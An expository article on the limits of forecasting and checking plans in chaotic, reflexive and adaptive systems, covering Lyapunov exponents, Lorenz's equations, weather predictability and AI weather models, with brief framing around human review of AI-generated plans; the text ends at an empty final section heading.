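# How far ahead the consequences of a plan can be checked in chaotic, reflexive and adaptive systems

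## What checking a plan requires, and what a predictability horizon is

A plan is a proposed course of action, or a rule for choosing actions, that a planner submits to a reviewer for approval before anyone carries it out. The planner and the reviewer may each be a human or an AI system. Much of the reviewer's work is forecasting, because whether it is a good idea to raise a dam, cut a tax or release an insect depends on what happens afterwards. In some systems, nobody can predict what will happen beyond a certain time, which can be a few days or many millions of years. That time depends on how fast small errors grow, whether people change their behaviour when they hear of the plan, whether living things adapt to it, and what the reviewer wants to know.

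### Why checking looks easier than planning

The verification-generation gap is the difference in difficulty between checking a proposed solution and finding one. The gap is wide for a sudoku, which may take an hour of trial and error to solve but only a minute to check for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A mathematical proof is similar if its author writes out every step, since someone who could never have found the proof can still follow it line by line or run it through a proof-checking program. The gap varies a lot from task to task. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that any layperson can quickly tell whether a large website works, even though engineers spent years on the code, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is often as much work as adding them.

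People who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves rely on this gap. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike acknowledges that humans will struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, because they are bad at finding subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a suspected bug, they can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

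Theory gives this hope only limited support. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check. That belief only concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing a solution. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and then stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. A reviewer can respond by rejecting any program that does not obviously halt and asking for a simpler one. That seems reasonable for software, but it helps much less with plans that act on the world, because the difficulty comes from the world, which the planner cannot simplify. Wei gives the example of a diet consisting only of bison and broccoli.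 The plan is simple, but it would still take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

Wei also describes how work done beforehand can make a solution easier to check. An answer key makes marking a competition mathematics problem trivial, and enough test cases let a programmer check code without reading it. A plan that plays out in the world has no answer key when it is approved, because the key would be a record of consequences that haven't happened yet. A reviewer can still check whether the sums add up, whether the steps are legal and possible in the stated order, and whether the planner has overlooked a known hazard, but a plan can pass all of these checks and still end badly.

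In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans cannot inspect a very capable AI's outputs to determine whether the consequences will be good, because those outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown domain, the real world, before they have their effects. He adds that if humans could fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions in advance, that AI would have to be much weaker than humans in the domain. This is too strong as a universal claim, since people could still check a superhuman system's directions to a railway station. How much of it holds for more ambitious plans depends on what people can forecast and how far ahead.

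How far ahead a plan can be checked matters in practice because of proposals to separate planning from approval in AI systems. Eric Drexler contrasts the familiar arrangement, in which a single agent with its own goals forms plans internally and acts on them, with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, generative models produce many different plans on request, most of which nobody uses. Separate critics help to compare the plans and select one, other systems carry it out in small steps with budgets and schedules, and independent monitoring guides revisions. Very capable models could fill any or all of these roles. Drexler thinks the arrangement fits jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, and he regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. An open agency depends heavily on whether the critics and the humans they advise can tell a good plan from a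 bad one before either is carried out, although the small steps and the monitoring reduce that dependence.

### What a horizon belongs to

The predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which forecasts of a stated quantity are no longer accurate enough for the decision at hand, where lead time means the interval between making a forecast and the moment it refers to. To make this exact, choose a quantity $q$, a forecaster $F$ and a measure of error, and write $e(\tau)$ for the average error of $F$'s forecasts of $q$ at lead time $\tau$. If the decision can tolerate an average error of at most $\Delta$, the horizon is

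$$T(q,\Delta,F)=\sup\{\tau : e(s)\le\Delta \text{ for every } s\le\tau\},$$

the longest lead time up to which the average error stays within the tolerance. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, give essentially this definition for ecology and add two complications. An average hides a spread, so an honest horizon comes with an upper and a lower estimate. And accuracy need not fall steadily. They cite work on the probability that a population shrinks almost to extinction, where certainty is high for the near and the distant future and low in between. A reviewer who has passed the horizon may, in such cases, come out on the other side of a blind spot.

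Under this definition, a predictability horizon depends on which question is asked about a system. The planets of the Solar System move chaotically. According to Zeebe (2015), *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior*, an error of one centimetre in a planet's position grows to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, within 90 to 150 million years. The planets' detailed paths therefore can't be forecast beyond roughly 100 million years. Zeebe also examined the coarser question of whether the Earth's orbit will stay stable, using 1,600 simulations of the next 5 billion years. He shifted Mercury's starting point by 1.75 millimetres from each run to the next, so all the starting points lay within three metres of each other, well inside the measurement uncertainty. The runs had diverged completely after about 100 million years, and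 in ten of them Mercury eventually hit Venus or the Sun. In none did the Earth have a close encounter with another planet or leave its stable orbit. The same equations and starting errors therefore give a horizon of about 100 million years for the Earth's position, and of at least 5 billion years for whether its orbit stays stable.

The longer figure also depends on the tolerance. Zeebe had left passing stars out of his simulations. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, included them in several thousand simulations over 5 billion years and found a chance of about 0.2 per cent that the Earth collides with another planet or is ejected from the Solar System. Zero failures in 1,600 runs would not rule out a risk of nearly that size anyway. A forecast that is right 998 times in 1,000 is excellent for most purposes, but a reviewer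 who could accept only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong would have to choose a horizon shorter than 5 billion years.

The horizon also depends on the forecasting method. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) examined forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard quantity in meteorology. Over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, a single run of the European weather centre's model did better than a reference drawn from past years' weather until day 17. An ensemble of 51 runs from slightly different starting states did better until day 22. Over the southern hemisphere the order reversed, with 21.5 days for the single run and 19 for the ensemble. The two kinds of forecast call for different error measures, which may explain some of the difference in the north, so a horizon should be reported with the measure used.

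Petchey and colleagues also distinguish the predictability a particular model achieves from what the best possible model would achieve. This matters for approving plans because the planner and reviewer can have different horizons for the same quantity. If the planner can forecast a river's flow usefully for twelve days and the reviewer for only seven, the reviewer must trust the planner or use the planner's model for days eight to twelve. Beyond the best possible model's horizon, neither can forecast the flow usefully, and it is not obvious whether this shared ignorance makes a superhuman planner's proposals any easier to judge.

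### Four reasons a forecast fails

Forecasters never know the present state exactly. Instruments have finite precision, and Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that thermal noise and quantum effects add uncertainty at small enough scales. These errors are usually harmless, but in a chaotic system they grow until the forecast is useless, and then even unlimited intelligence cannot recover the lost information. Forecasters can often still predict statistics, such as roughly how many storms to expect next winter, even when they cannot predict the dates. Heninger and Johnson warn that this also fails in some systems, where the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

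Forecasters also get the laws wrong or leave something out, and this can make better measurement pointless. Petchey and colleagues tested how such errors combine with measurement errors, using the Ricker model, a simple equation that gives the size of a population from one generation to the next, at settings that make it chaotic. They treated one run of the model as the truth and another, with slightly wrong numbers, as the forecast. The correlation between the two fell to near zero within 30 generations. When the forecaster was very unsure of the growth rate, a more accurate count of the starting population did not extend the horizon; it helped only when the growth rate was already fairly well known. Adding chance births and deaths to the "true" population made the horizon very short regardless. One party may also know laws that another does not. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI essay is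 an air conditioner, whose complete design people in the thirteenth century could study and still not understand why cold air comes out.

Sometimes the forecaster knows enough but the computation takes too long. Zeebe's simulations occupied a supercomputer for about six weeks. He estimates that calculating the probability of a large change in Mercury's orbit to within a tenth of a percentage point would take at least 20,000 runs, or well over a year at the same rate. In the extreme case, which scientists call computational irreducibility, the only way to learn the outcome is to watch the real system. Computation also introduces errors. The standard algorithm for such long simulations went wrong when Mercury came close to Venus. In one run, the result still passed the usual accuracy test, conservation of energy, so a reviewer relying on that test would have accepted a wrong answer. When a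 more careful method was started from the same point, Mercury's orbit stayed fairly stable for several million years.

The system may also react to the forecast or to the plan. If a newspaper predicts a petrol shortage, drivers fill their tanks, and pumps that might have lasted the week run dry. Better instruments and faster computers don't solve this problem, because the forecaster has to account for the drivers' response to the forecast, and then for their response to the revised forecast.

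### Chaotic, reflexive and adaptive systems

Suppose a dam operator submits a schedule for how much water to release each day over the next three months. Whether the reservoir overflows depends on the rain, which the schedule does not affect. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that it is deterministic but small differences in its starting state grow, on average, exponentially. The schedule is hard for a reviewer to check because nobody can measure today's atmosphere accurately enough to predict what it will do in ten weeks.

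Suppose a finance ministry announces in October that anyone who buys an electric car from January onwards will get a tax credit. The car market is a reflexive system, meaning that its participants react to forecasts, models or plans about it, and their reactions change the outcome. Some people who meant to buy in October now wait, and dealers may raise their January prices to capture part of the credit. A reviewer who estimates the credit's effect from last year's sales is relying on the behaviour of buyers who expected no credit.

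Suppose an agriculture department wants to introduce a predator to control a crop pest. The pest, the predator and everything else they eat or compete with form an adaptive system, in which the parts change their behaviour or inherited traits in response to an intervention. The predator may switch to a harmless native insect that is easier to catch. Pests that escape the predator leave more offspring, and after enough generations most of the pests may be hard to catch. A rough way to tell the last two cases apart is to consider what would happen if the plan were secret. The insects would respond in the same way, whereas October's car sales would not change if the ministry kept the credit secret until January.

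Real plans often involve more than one of these kinds of system. For example, farmers below the dam may read the release schedule and plant closer to the river. Even when a system adapts, a reviewer can sometimes still check a plan by choosing which outcome to forecast. Petchey and colleagues simulated a community of competing species and compared forecasts of one species' abundance with forecasts of total biomass. The two forecast horizons were about equal without evolution, but when the simulation included evolution, the horizon for total biomass was consistently longer, possibly because some species made up for the losses of others.

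The dam operator's schedule is an open-loop plan, a sequence of actions fixed in advance. A closed-loop plan is a rule that chooses each action from the latest observations, such as releasing more water when the reservoir is above a certain mark and less when it is below. A reviewer needs a forecast of three months' rain to judge the schedule. The rule can be judged without knowing when the rain will come, but the reviewer has to check whether it works for every pattern of rain that might occur, including a storm that fills the reservoir faster than the gates can empty it. This is closer to testing a program on all its possible inputs, and it can be the harder task. A closed-loop plan also requires that some action still be possible when the observations arrive. The ministry can amend its tax credit next year, but nobody can recall a predator that has bred and spread, so the decision to release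 one has to rely almost entirely on the forecast available that day.

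## How small errors grow in chaotic systems

An error in measuring the present state often grows slowly. For example, a 1 per cent error in a train's speed puts its predicted position off by one kilometre after 100 kilometres and by two after 200. In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially, and we can calculate with simple arithmetic when it will become too large.

### A game of pinball

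AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between disks are $L = 5$ centimetres. A player launches the ball twice in the same direction, but the second path runs a tiny distance $d$ to one side of the first. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes it at two points where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least $d/R$. Reflection doubles this difference, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of at least $2d/R$ to each other. After crossing the gap, they are at least $2Ld/R = 5d$ apart.

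The next bounce multiplies the distance by five again. If the paths start $10^{-10}$ metres apart, about the width of an atom, they are $5^{12}\times 10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, apart after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one path hits the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk. Placing the ball a thousand times more precisely would delay this miss by only about four bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625 and five multiply it by 3,125.

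AI Impacts argues that nobody could do even this, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball to within less than an atom's width. The principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but AI Impacts overstates the limit, which is smaller for heavier objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it is nearer $10^{-17}$ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even that precision would only raise the total from 12 bounces to about 22, and other disturbances, such as collisions with air molecules, would spoil the forecast sooner.

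### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

In a system that changes continuously, a small error multiplies by a roughly constant factor per unit of time. If it is $\delta_0$ at the start, then after a time $t$ it is

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby states of the system move apart. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the exact definition:

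$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

The inner limit keeps the error so small that it never approaches the size of the system, and the outer one averages its growth over a very long time. A positive $\lambda$ is the usual sign of chaos. Setting $\delta(t)$ equal to the tolerated error $\Delta$ and solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

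$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

For the pinball, $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce, and a tolerance of 2.4 centimetres gives 12 bounces again.

The horizon grows only logarithmically as measurements improve. Each halving of the initial error extends it by the same amount, the time an error takes to double. Adding ten doubling times requires measurements about a thousand times better, and adding twenty requires measurements about a million times better. Only the ratio $\Delta/\delta_0$ of tolerated error to initial error matters, so doubling the tolerated error extends the horizon exactly as much as halving the initial error. A reviewer whose measurements are a thousand times worse than the planner's has a horizon only about ten doubling times shorter, as long as both use the same correct model.

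A mistake about the system itself can harm a forecast as much as a mistake about its starting state. *A connection between Lyapunov exponents and sensitive dependence on parameters* (2022) tests this on a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Slightly wrong values for the two masses made the forecast diverge from the true motion in much the same way as a slightly wrong starting position did.

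### Lorenz's three equations

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this sensitivity by accident in about 1961. He wanted to re-examine part of a run of a simple weather model, so he restarted it using numbers from an earlier printout. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so the new starting values were slightly off. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. According to *The coyote who found chaos* (2026), he checked the input, restarted the program and got the same result.

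That model had twelve variables. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour with only three, in a simplified description of a layer of fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\sigma(Y-X),\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=rX-Y-XZ,\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=XY-bZ.$$

$X$ measures how fast the fluid circulates, $Y$ the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and $Z$ how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between bottom and top. The number $r$ measures the strength of the heating. Lorenz set $\sigma=10$ and $b=8/3$, and he set $r=28$, slightly above the value of 24.74 at which a steady circulation becomes unstable. After an initial surge, the simulated fluid circulated in one direction with slowly growing oscillations until about step 1,650. Then it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals.

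Lorenz also gave a general argument that a system must be sensitive to small errors if its state stays within fixed bounds but never settles into repetition. Such a system eventually returns very close to an earlier state. If nearby states stayed close together, it would then go through almost the same history again and keep repeating itself. Since it never settles into repetition, some nearby states must move apart.

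Two states that start close together can't keep moving apart forever if the system stays within bounds. The set of possible states has to fold back over itself, and Lorenz illustrated this with a rule that imitates how each peak in $Z$ depends on the one before. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the result is more than 1, subtracts it from 2. Doubling stretches the distance between two numbers, and the subtraction folds them back into range. If one forecaster starts from 0.310 and another from 0.311, then after eight steps they have 0.640 and 0.384, and the difference has grown from 0.001 to 0.256. After the ninth step they have 0.720 and 0.768. The fold has brought these values closer by coincidence, so the forecasters can't infer that their later values will also be close.

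The Lyapunov exponent is an average, so the horizon on a given occasion may be longer or shorter than the average one. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows this with Lorenz's three equations. A small ring of uncertainty does not grow at all for a while from some starting states, but from others it soon spreads so widely that nobody can say which way the fluid will turn. Weather forecasters estimate the horizon for a particular day from how fast the runs in an ensemble spread apart. A reviewer can do the same with any plan that comes with a working model.

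### When smaller errors grow faster

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that some fluids can't be forecast beyond a certain time, however good the instruments. Under the horizon formula, by contrast, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast only a little, but enough improvements could in principle extend it to any length. The atmosphere contains weather systems thousands of kilometres across, with clouds inside them and small eddies inside the clouds. Errors in the small motions grow faster than errors in the large ones, and then spread into the larger motions.

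In *Predictability*, the talk that popularized the butterfly effect, Lorenz (1972) estimated that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days, while errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less. Halving the errors in the broad pattern would therefore extend the forecast by about three days if there were no other sources of error, but halving the errors in cloud positions would add only hours or less. Lorenz considered the spread of errors from small to large motions less firmly established than the doubling times.

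Palmer explains with a sum why the horizon might be finite. Suppose a weather model with perfect observations gives useful forecasts for seven days, and its only flaw is that it ignores everything smaller than its grid boxes. Halving the size of the boxes removes the larger of the ignored motions, but errors in the remaining ones grow twice as fast, so the horizon increases by only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. The total is

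$$7\times\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=14\text{ days},$$

even with infinitely small boxes. The factor of one half is only for illustration. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide changes in about 0.63 of the time, and then the sum comes to 2.7 times its first term instead of twice. In Lorenz's 1969 calculation, the horizon was about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

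What separates this from ordinary chaos is that the growth rate depends on the size of the error. In ordinary chaos $\lambda$ is the same for all small errors. In turbulence, Valadão and colleagues give $\lambda(\delta)\approx\varepsilon/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the error in the velocity and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which energy passes through the flow. An error half as large therefore grows four times as fast. Adding up the time that the error spends at each size gives

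$$T\approx\int_{\delta_0}^{\Delta}\frac{d\delta}{\delta\,\lambda(\delta)}\approx\frac{\Delta^2-\delta_0^2}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a forecaster reduces the initial error from a tenth of the tolerated error to a ten-thousandth of it. In ordinary chaos this makes the forecast horizon four times as long. In turbulence it makes the horizon 1 per cent longer, and removing the rest of the error would add almost nothing. *A Renormalization Group Approach to Spontaneous Stochasticity* (2020) draws the same distinction by fixing a future date and letting the initial error shrink towards zero. The error on that date then shrinks towards zero in ordinary chaos, but not in turbulence.

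The formula for turbulence stops working for the smallest eddies, because viscosity smooths out the motion at that size and errors grow exponentially again. A forecaster could in principle gain more time there by reducing the initial error, but the reduction needed is enormous. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across. On their figures, extending the horizon by 100 seconds would mean shrinking the initial error by a factor of roughly $10^{13{,}700}$, which the random motion of molecules makes impossible. They also simulated the smallest disturbances, comparable to the flap of a butterfly's wings, in a simplified model of turbulence. Viscosity at first shrank these disturbances, sometimes until they were indistinguishable from molecular noise.

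Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody had proved a finite prediction horizon for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. A finite horizon also requires small eddies to carry enough energy. The main objection to the 1969 calculation, discussed in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that energy in large weather systems falls off with decreasing size more steeply than Lorenz's main example assumed. If it falls off steeply enough, eddies of every size change equally fast, each refinement of the grid adds the same amount of forecast time, and the horizon has no upper limit. In support of a finite horizon, Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025) report in *Beyond chaos* that detailed simulations of turbulence show errors spreading from small motions to large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026)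 searches a laboratory record of a turbulent flow for moments when the flow was in nearly the same state, follows how they diverged, and finds the different kinds of growth that the theory predicts.

A model can forecast a chaotic system well and still be a poor guide to how far ahead that system can be forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained neural networks on a system of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller than the true system's. Yet its forecasts of the slow variables had about one-seventh the error of those from a network trained on all the variables. A model can therefore learn the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. A reviewer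 who slightly changes such a model's starting state and sees little change in the results may conclude that the horizon is much longer than it is.

### Horizons from bounces to millions of years

The same machine can have very different prediction horizons, depending on its settings and how it starts. *Dynamics and non-integrability of the variable-length double pendulum* (2026) maps the Lyapunov exponent of a double pendulum with a variable length. Motion usually counted as chaotic when the exponent was above 0.003, and the largest exponent was about 2.1. With the same instruments and tolerance, the horizon at the most chaotic setting is therefore about 700 times shorter than at the 0.003 threshold. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, found that an ordinary double pendulum can swing regularly or chaotically at the same energy,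 depending on how it starts. Regular motion predominates at low and high energies, while chaotic motion is abundant at intermediate ones.

At the slow end are the planets, where Zeebe's figures imply that a small error in position doubles every 2 to 3.4 million years.

| System | Time for a small error to double | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball between three disks | 0.43 bounces | about 4 bounces |
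| Double pendulum at its most chaotic setting | 0.33 units of the model's time | 3.3 units |
| Broad weather pattern, if small eddies did not matter | 3 days | 30 days |
| Positions of the planets | 2 to 3.4 million years | 20 to 34 million years |

The 30 days in the third row come from the exponential formula. Nobody expects to gain that much in practice, because errors from the smaller motions affect the forecast before then.

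### What a forecaster can still know past the horizon

Some quantities stay constant even when the motion is chaotic. The pinball on its frictionless board keeps the same speed, so a forecaster who has lost track of it after 12 bounces still knows how fast it is going. Energy also stays constant in any system without friction or outside forcing. A heated fluid does not conserve its energy, but Lorenz showed in 1963 that the three variables in his model of one always end up within fixed bounds. A reviewer who only needs to know whether a quantity will stay below some limit may therefore not need to forecast its path.

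Averages and frequencies can often still be predicted, too. Under the doubling-and-folding rule, nobody who knows the starting number to three decimal places can say where the sequence will be after twenty steps, but almost every starting number leads to a sequence that spends half its time above one half. Lorenz argued in 1972 that a flap of a butterfly's wings might prevent a tornado as easily as cause one, and that over the years such small disturbances change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur, but not how often they occur. He thought that weekly average temperatures and weekly rainfall might be predictable further ahead than the weather pattern itself. This could help the reviewer of a dam's release schedule, who cares more about how much rain falls in a week than about the hour it falls.

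These statistics describe a system under particular conditions, which a plan may change. In Lorenz's equations, reducing the heating $r$ from 28 to 20 makes the steady circulation stable, so a fluid already close to it settles down and stops reversing. Anyone judging a plan to turn down the heat would have to work out the statistics again for the new value of $r$ rather than rely on the record of past reversals.

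Heninger and Johnson warn that even statistics can fail in two kinds of chaos. In non-stationary chaos, a system may behave one way for a very long time, then switch rather suddenly to another behavior that lasts just as long, so even a long record may cover only one of them. In multistable chaos, the long-run statistics depend on where the system starts. The double pendulum illustrates the difficulty, because its energy alone does not determine whether it will swing regularly or tumble. A reviewer can look for multistability by running the model from many widely separated starting states and checking whether the averages agree. Non-stationary chaos is harder to rule out, because a run that looks steady may have been too short to include a switch.

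## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

The weather's predictability horizon is the best measured of any chaotic system, because forecasting centres predict the weather every day and can soon check their forecasts. Since the 1960s, most meteorologists have held that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. AI weather models make it possible to ask whether that limit comes from the atmosphere or from earlier forecasting methods.

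### Where the two-week limit comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week estimate to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The estimate therefore depended on the size of the starting errors, and better measurements would have extended it. Errors grew faster in later models, generally doubling every two to four days according to Lorenz (1975). If errors double every two days, they grow 128-fold in two weeks, so a two-week forecast needs starting measurements about 18 times more accurate than Charney's figure implied.

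The modern case for the limit rests on Lorenz's 1969 argument that fast-growing errors in small-scale motions spread to larger ones. Researchers test it with twin experiments, in which they run a detailed physics-based model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the runs take to differ as much as two states picked at random for that time of year.

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly forecasts from slightly different starting states diverge. They ran the European weather centre's model ten times from each of six dates. When the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in real forecasts, the runs for the middle latitudes were no longer usefully similar after 10 to 12 days. When the differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. One forecast starting on 24 December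 2015 missed a cold spell that hit northern Europe 15 days later. After a tiny change to its starting state, the same model predicted extreme cold over most of the United States.

They described the growth of the error with the equation

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}=(\alpha\varepsilon+\beta)(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The rate $\alpha$ describes how errors grow in large weather systems, and $\beta$ is the error that small motions such as thunderstorms keep feeding in. If $\beta$ were zero, this would be ordinary chaos, with no upper limit on the horizon. With a positive $\beta$ the error grows even if it starts at zero, and solving the equation gives the time it takes to reach a tolerated level $\Delta$:

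$$T=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}\,\ln\frac{\beta+\alpha\Delta}{\beta(1-\Delta)}.$$

This is the longest horizon that perfect measurements could allow. With the values that Zhang and colleagues fitted, cutting the starting error from a tenth of today's to almost none would gain perhaps hours. Returns already diminish before that point. They estimate that halving today's error would gain about two days. If errors doubled at a constant rate, a tenfold reduction would then gain more than six days, but in the simulations it gained three to five. Smaller features have much shorter horizons, less than three days for anything under 200 kilometres across and less than ten for anything under 1,000.

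Other physics-based estimates are similar or somewhat longer. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) changed the temperatures in a model with a 4-kilometre grid by about a hundredth of a degree. The resulting errors grew through storms for two days and then grew with the large weather systems, and the paper put the forecasting limit at two to three weeks. *Estimating the Intrinsic Limit of Predictability Using a Stochastic Convection Scheme* (Selz, 2019) used random disturbances to represent storms. According to Vonich and Hakim, this group of experiments shows that errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

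All these experiments assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere, and nobody can test this by running the atmosphere twice. Forecasters had also not reached the limit. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal stays above 0.6. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best forecasts were useful for around 10 days, up from 7 three decades earlier.

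### AI weather models

A physics-based model calculates the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, usually 6 to 24, from its state at one moment. The training data usually comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. To forecast further ahead, the AI model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

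One way to forecast the weather from past data alone is to search the records for a close match to today's weather and assume that the same things will happen next. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this method would need about $10^{30}$ years of records. Neural networks do not need a match for the whole atmosphere, because they can generalize from similar events, including events in other regions.

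As of 2026, AI models are more accurate than the best physics-based models on many standard measures up to about ten days ahead. They are also 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), and leading forecasting centres have begun to use them operationally. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models can still do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which are missing from the training data. They also depend on physics-based models for that data and generally for their starting states.

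The advantage shrinks beyond two weeks. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) attributes this largely to training models to predict fine details that are unpredictable so far ahead. Its model predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched the European centre's physics-based ensemble and did better on several measures in weeks five and six. This extends the horizon by changing what is forecast, as in the earlier examples of weekly rainfall and total biomass. AI has made forecasts within the two weeks better, with much less computing, but in everyday use it has not made the weather of a particular day predictable a month ahead.

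### Starting states that work for a month

Vonich and Hakim, however, argue that the two-week limit is wrong. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to search for the starting states that would have given the best forecasts. They did this for 732 starting times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020.

For each one they ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 record of the atmosphere and compared it with the actual weather. They then calculated how changing each number in the starting state would affect the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process up to 100 times. They continued these adjustments as they lengthened the forecast three days at a time, up to 14 days.

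At ten days, the adjusted starting states cut the average squared error by 86 per cent, and by at least 77 per cent in every case, so a typical error fell to a little over a third of its former size. Extending the adjustment to 32 days for 61 of the starting times, with more precise arithmetic, produced 15-day forecasts about as accurate as ordinary 5-day ones. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, the correlation stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5, and the forecasts still had some detectable skill on day 33.

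Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting state for 1 March required data on the weather for the rest of March. The results show that such states exist, at least for GraphCast, but not that anyone can find them in time to make a forecast. The average correction strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from corrections specific to each date.

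These states may not show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month. Vonich and Hakim reason that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should work for longer, but the doubling-and-folding rule from the last section suggests a reason for doubt. Suppose the starting number is known to lie between 0.310 and 0.311, and the only record kept is whether each later number is above or below one half. For any sequence of highs and lows from the twelfth step on, even one produced by tossing a coin, some starting number in that range leads to it. Finding that number afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted the coin. The later steps depend on ever finer digits of the starting number, and Vonich and Hakim likewise found that longer forecasts needed ever finer adjustments. GraphCast is far more constrained than this rule and probably could not reproduce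 an arbitrary month of weather. This could be tested by joining the first half of one year's March to the second half of another's and checking whether the method can fit the result.

They ran a different test, giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, another AI model. If the adjustments had simply corrected mistakes in the record of the atmosphere, they should have helped any good model. Pangu-Weather's squared error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, when GraphCast's had fallen by 62 per cent. Part of the gap may exist because Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two successive states that GraphCast uses and has no input for vertical wind. But much of the adjustment seems to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

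Vonich and Hakim's follow-up of November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens that suspicion. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers, compared with 10.8 million in the starting state, again cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. A better fit is therefore not enough to tell whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

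They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this restriction, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without it. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Even these figures may overstate the improvement in the starting states, because both models learned from ERA5 and may share its errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting.

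### Accurate models without the butterfly effect

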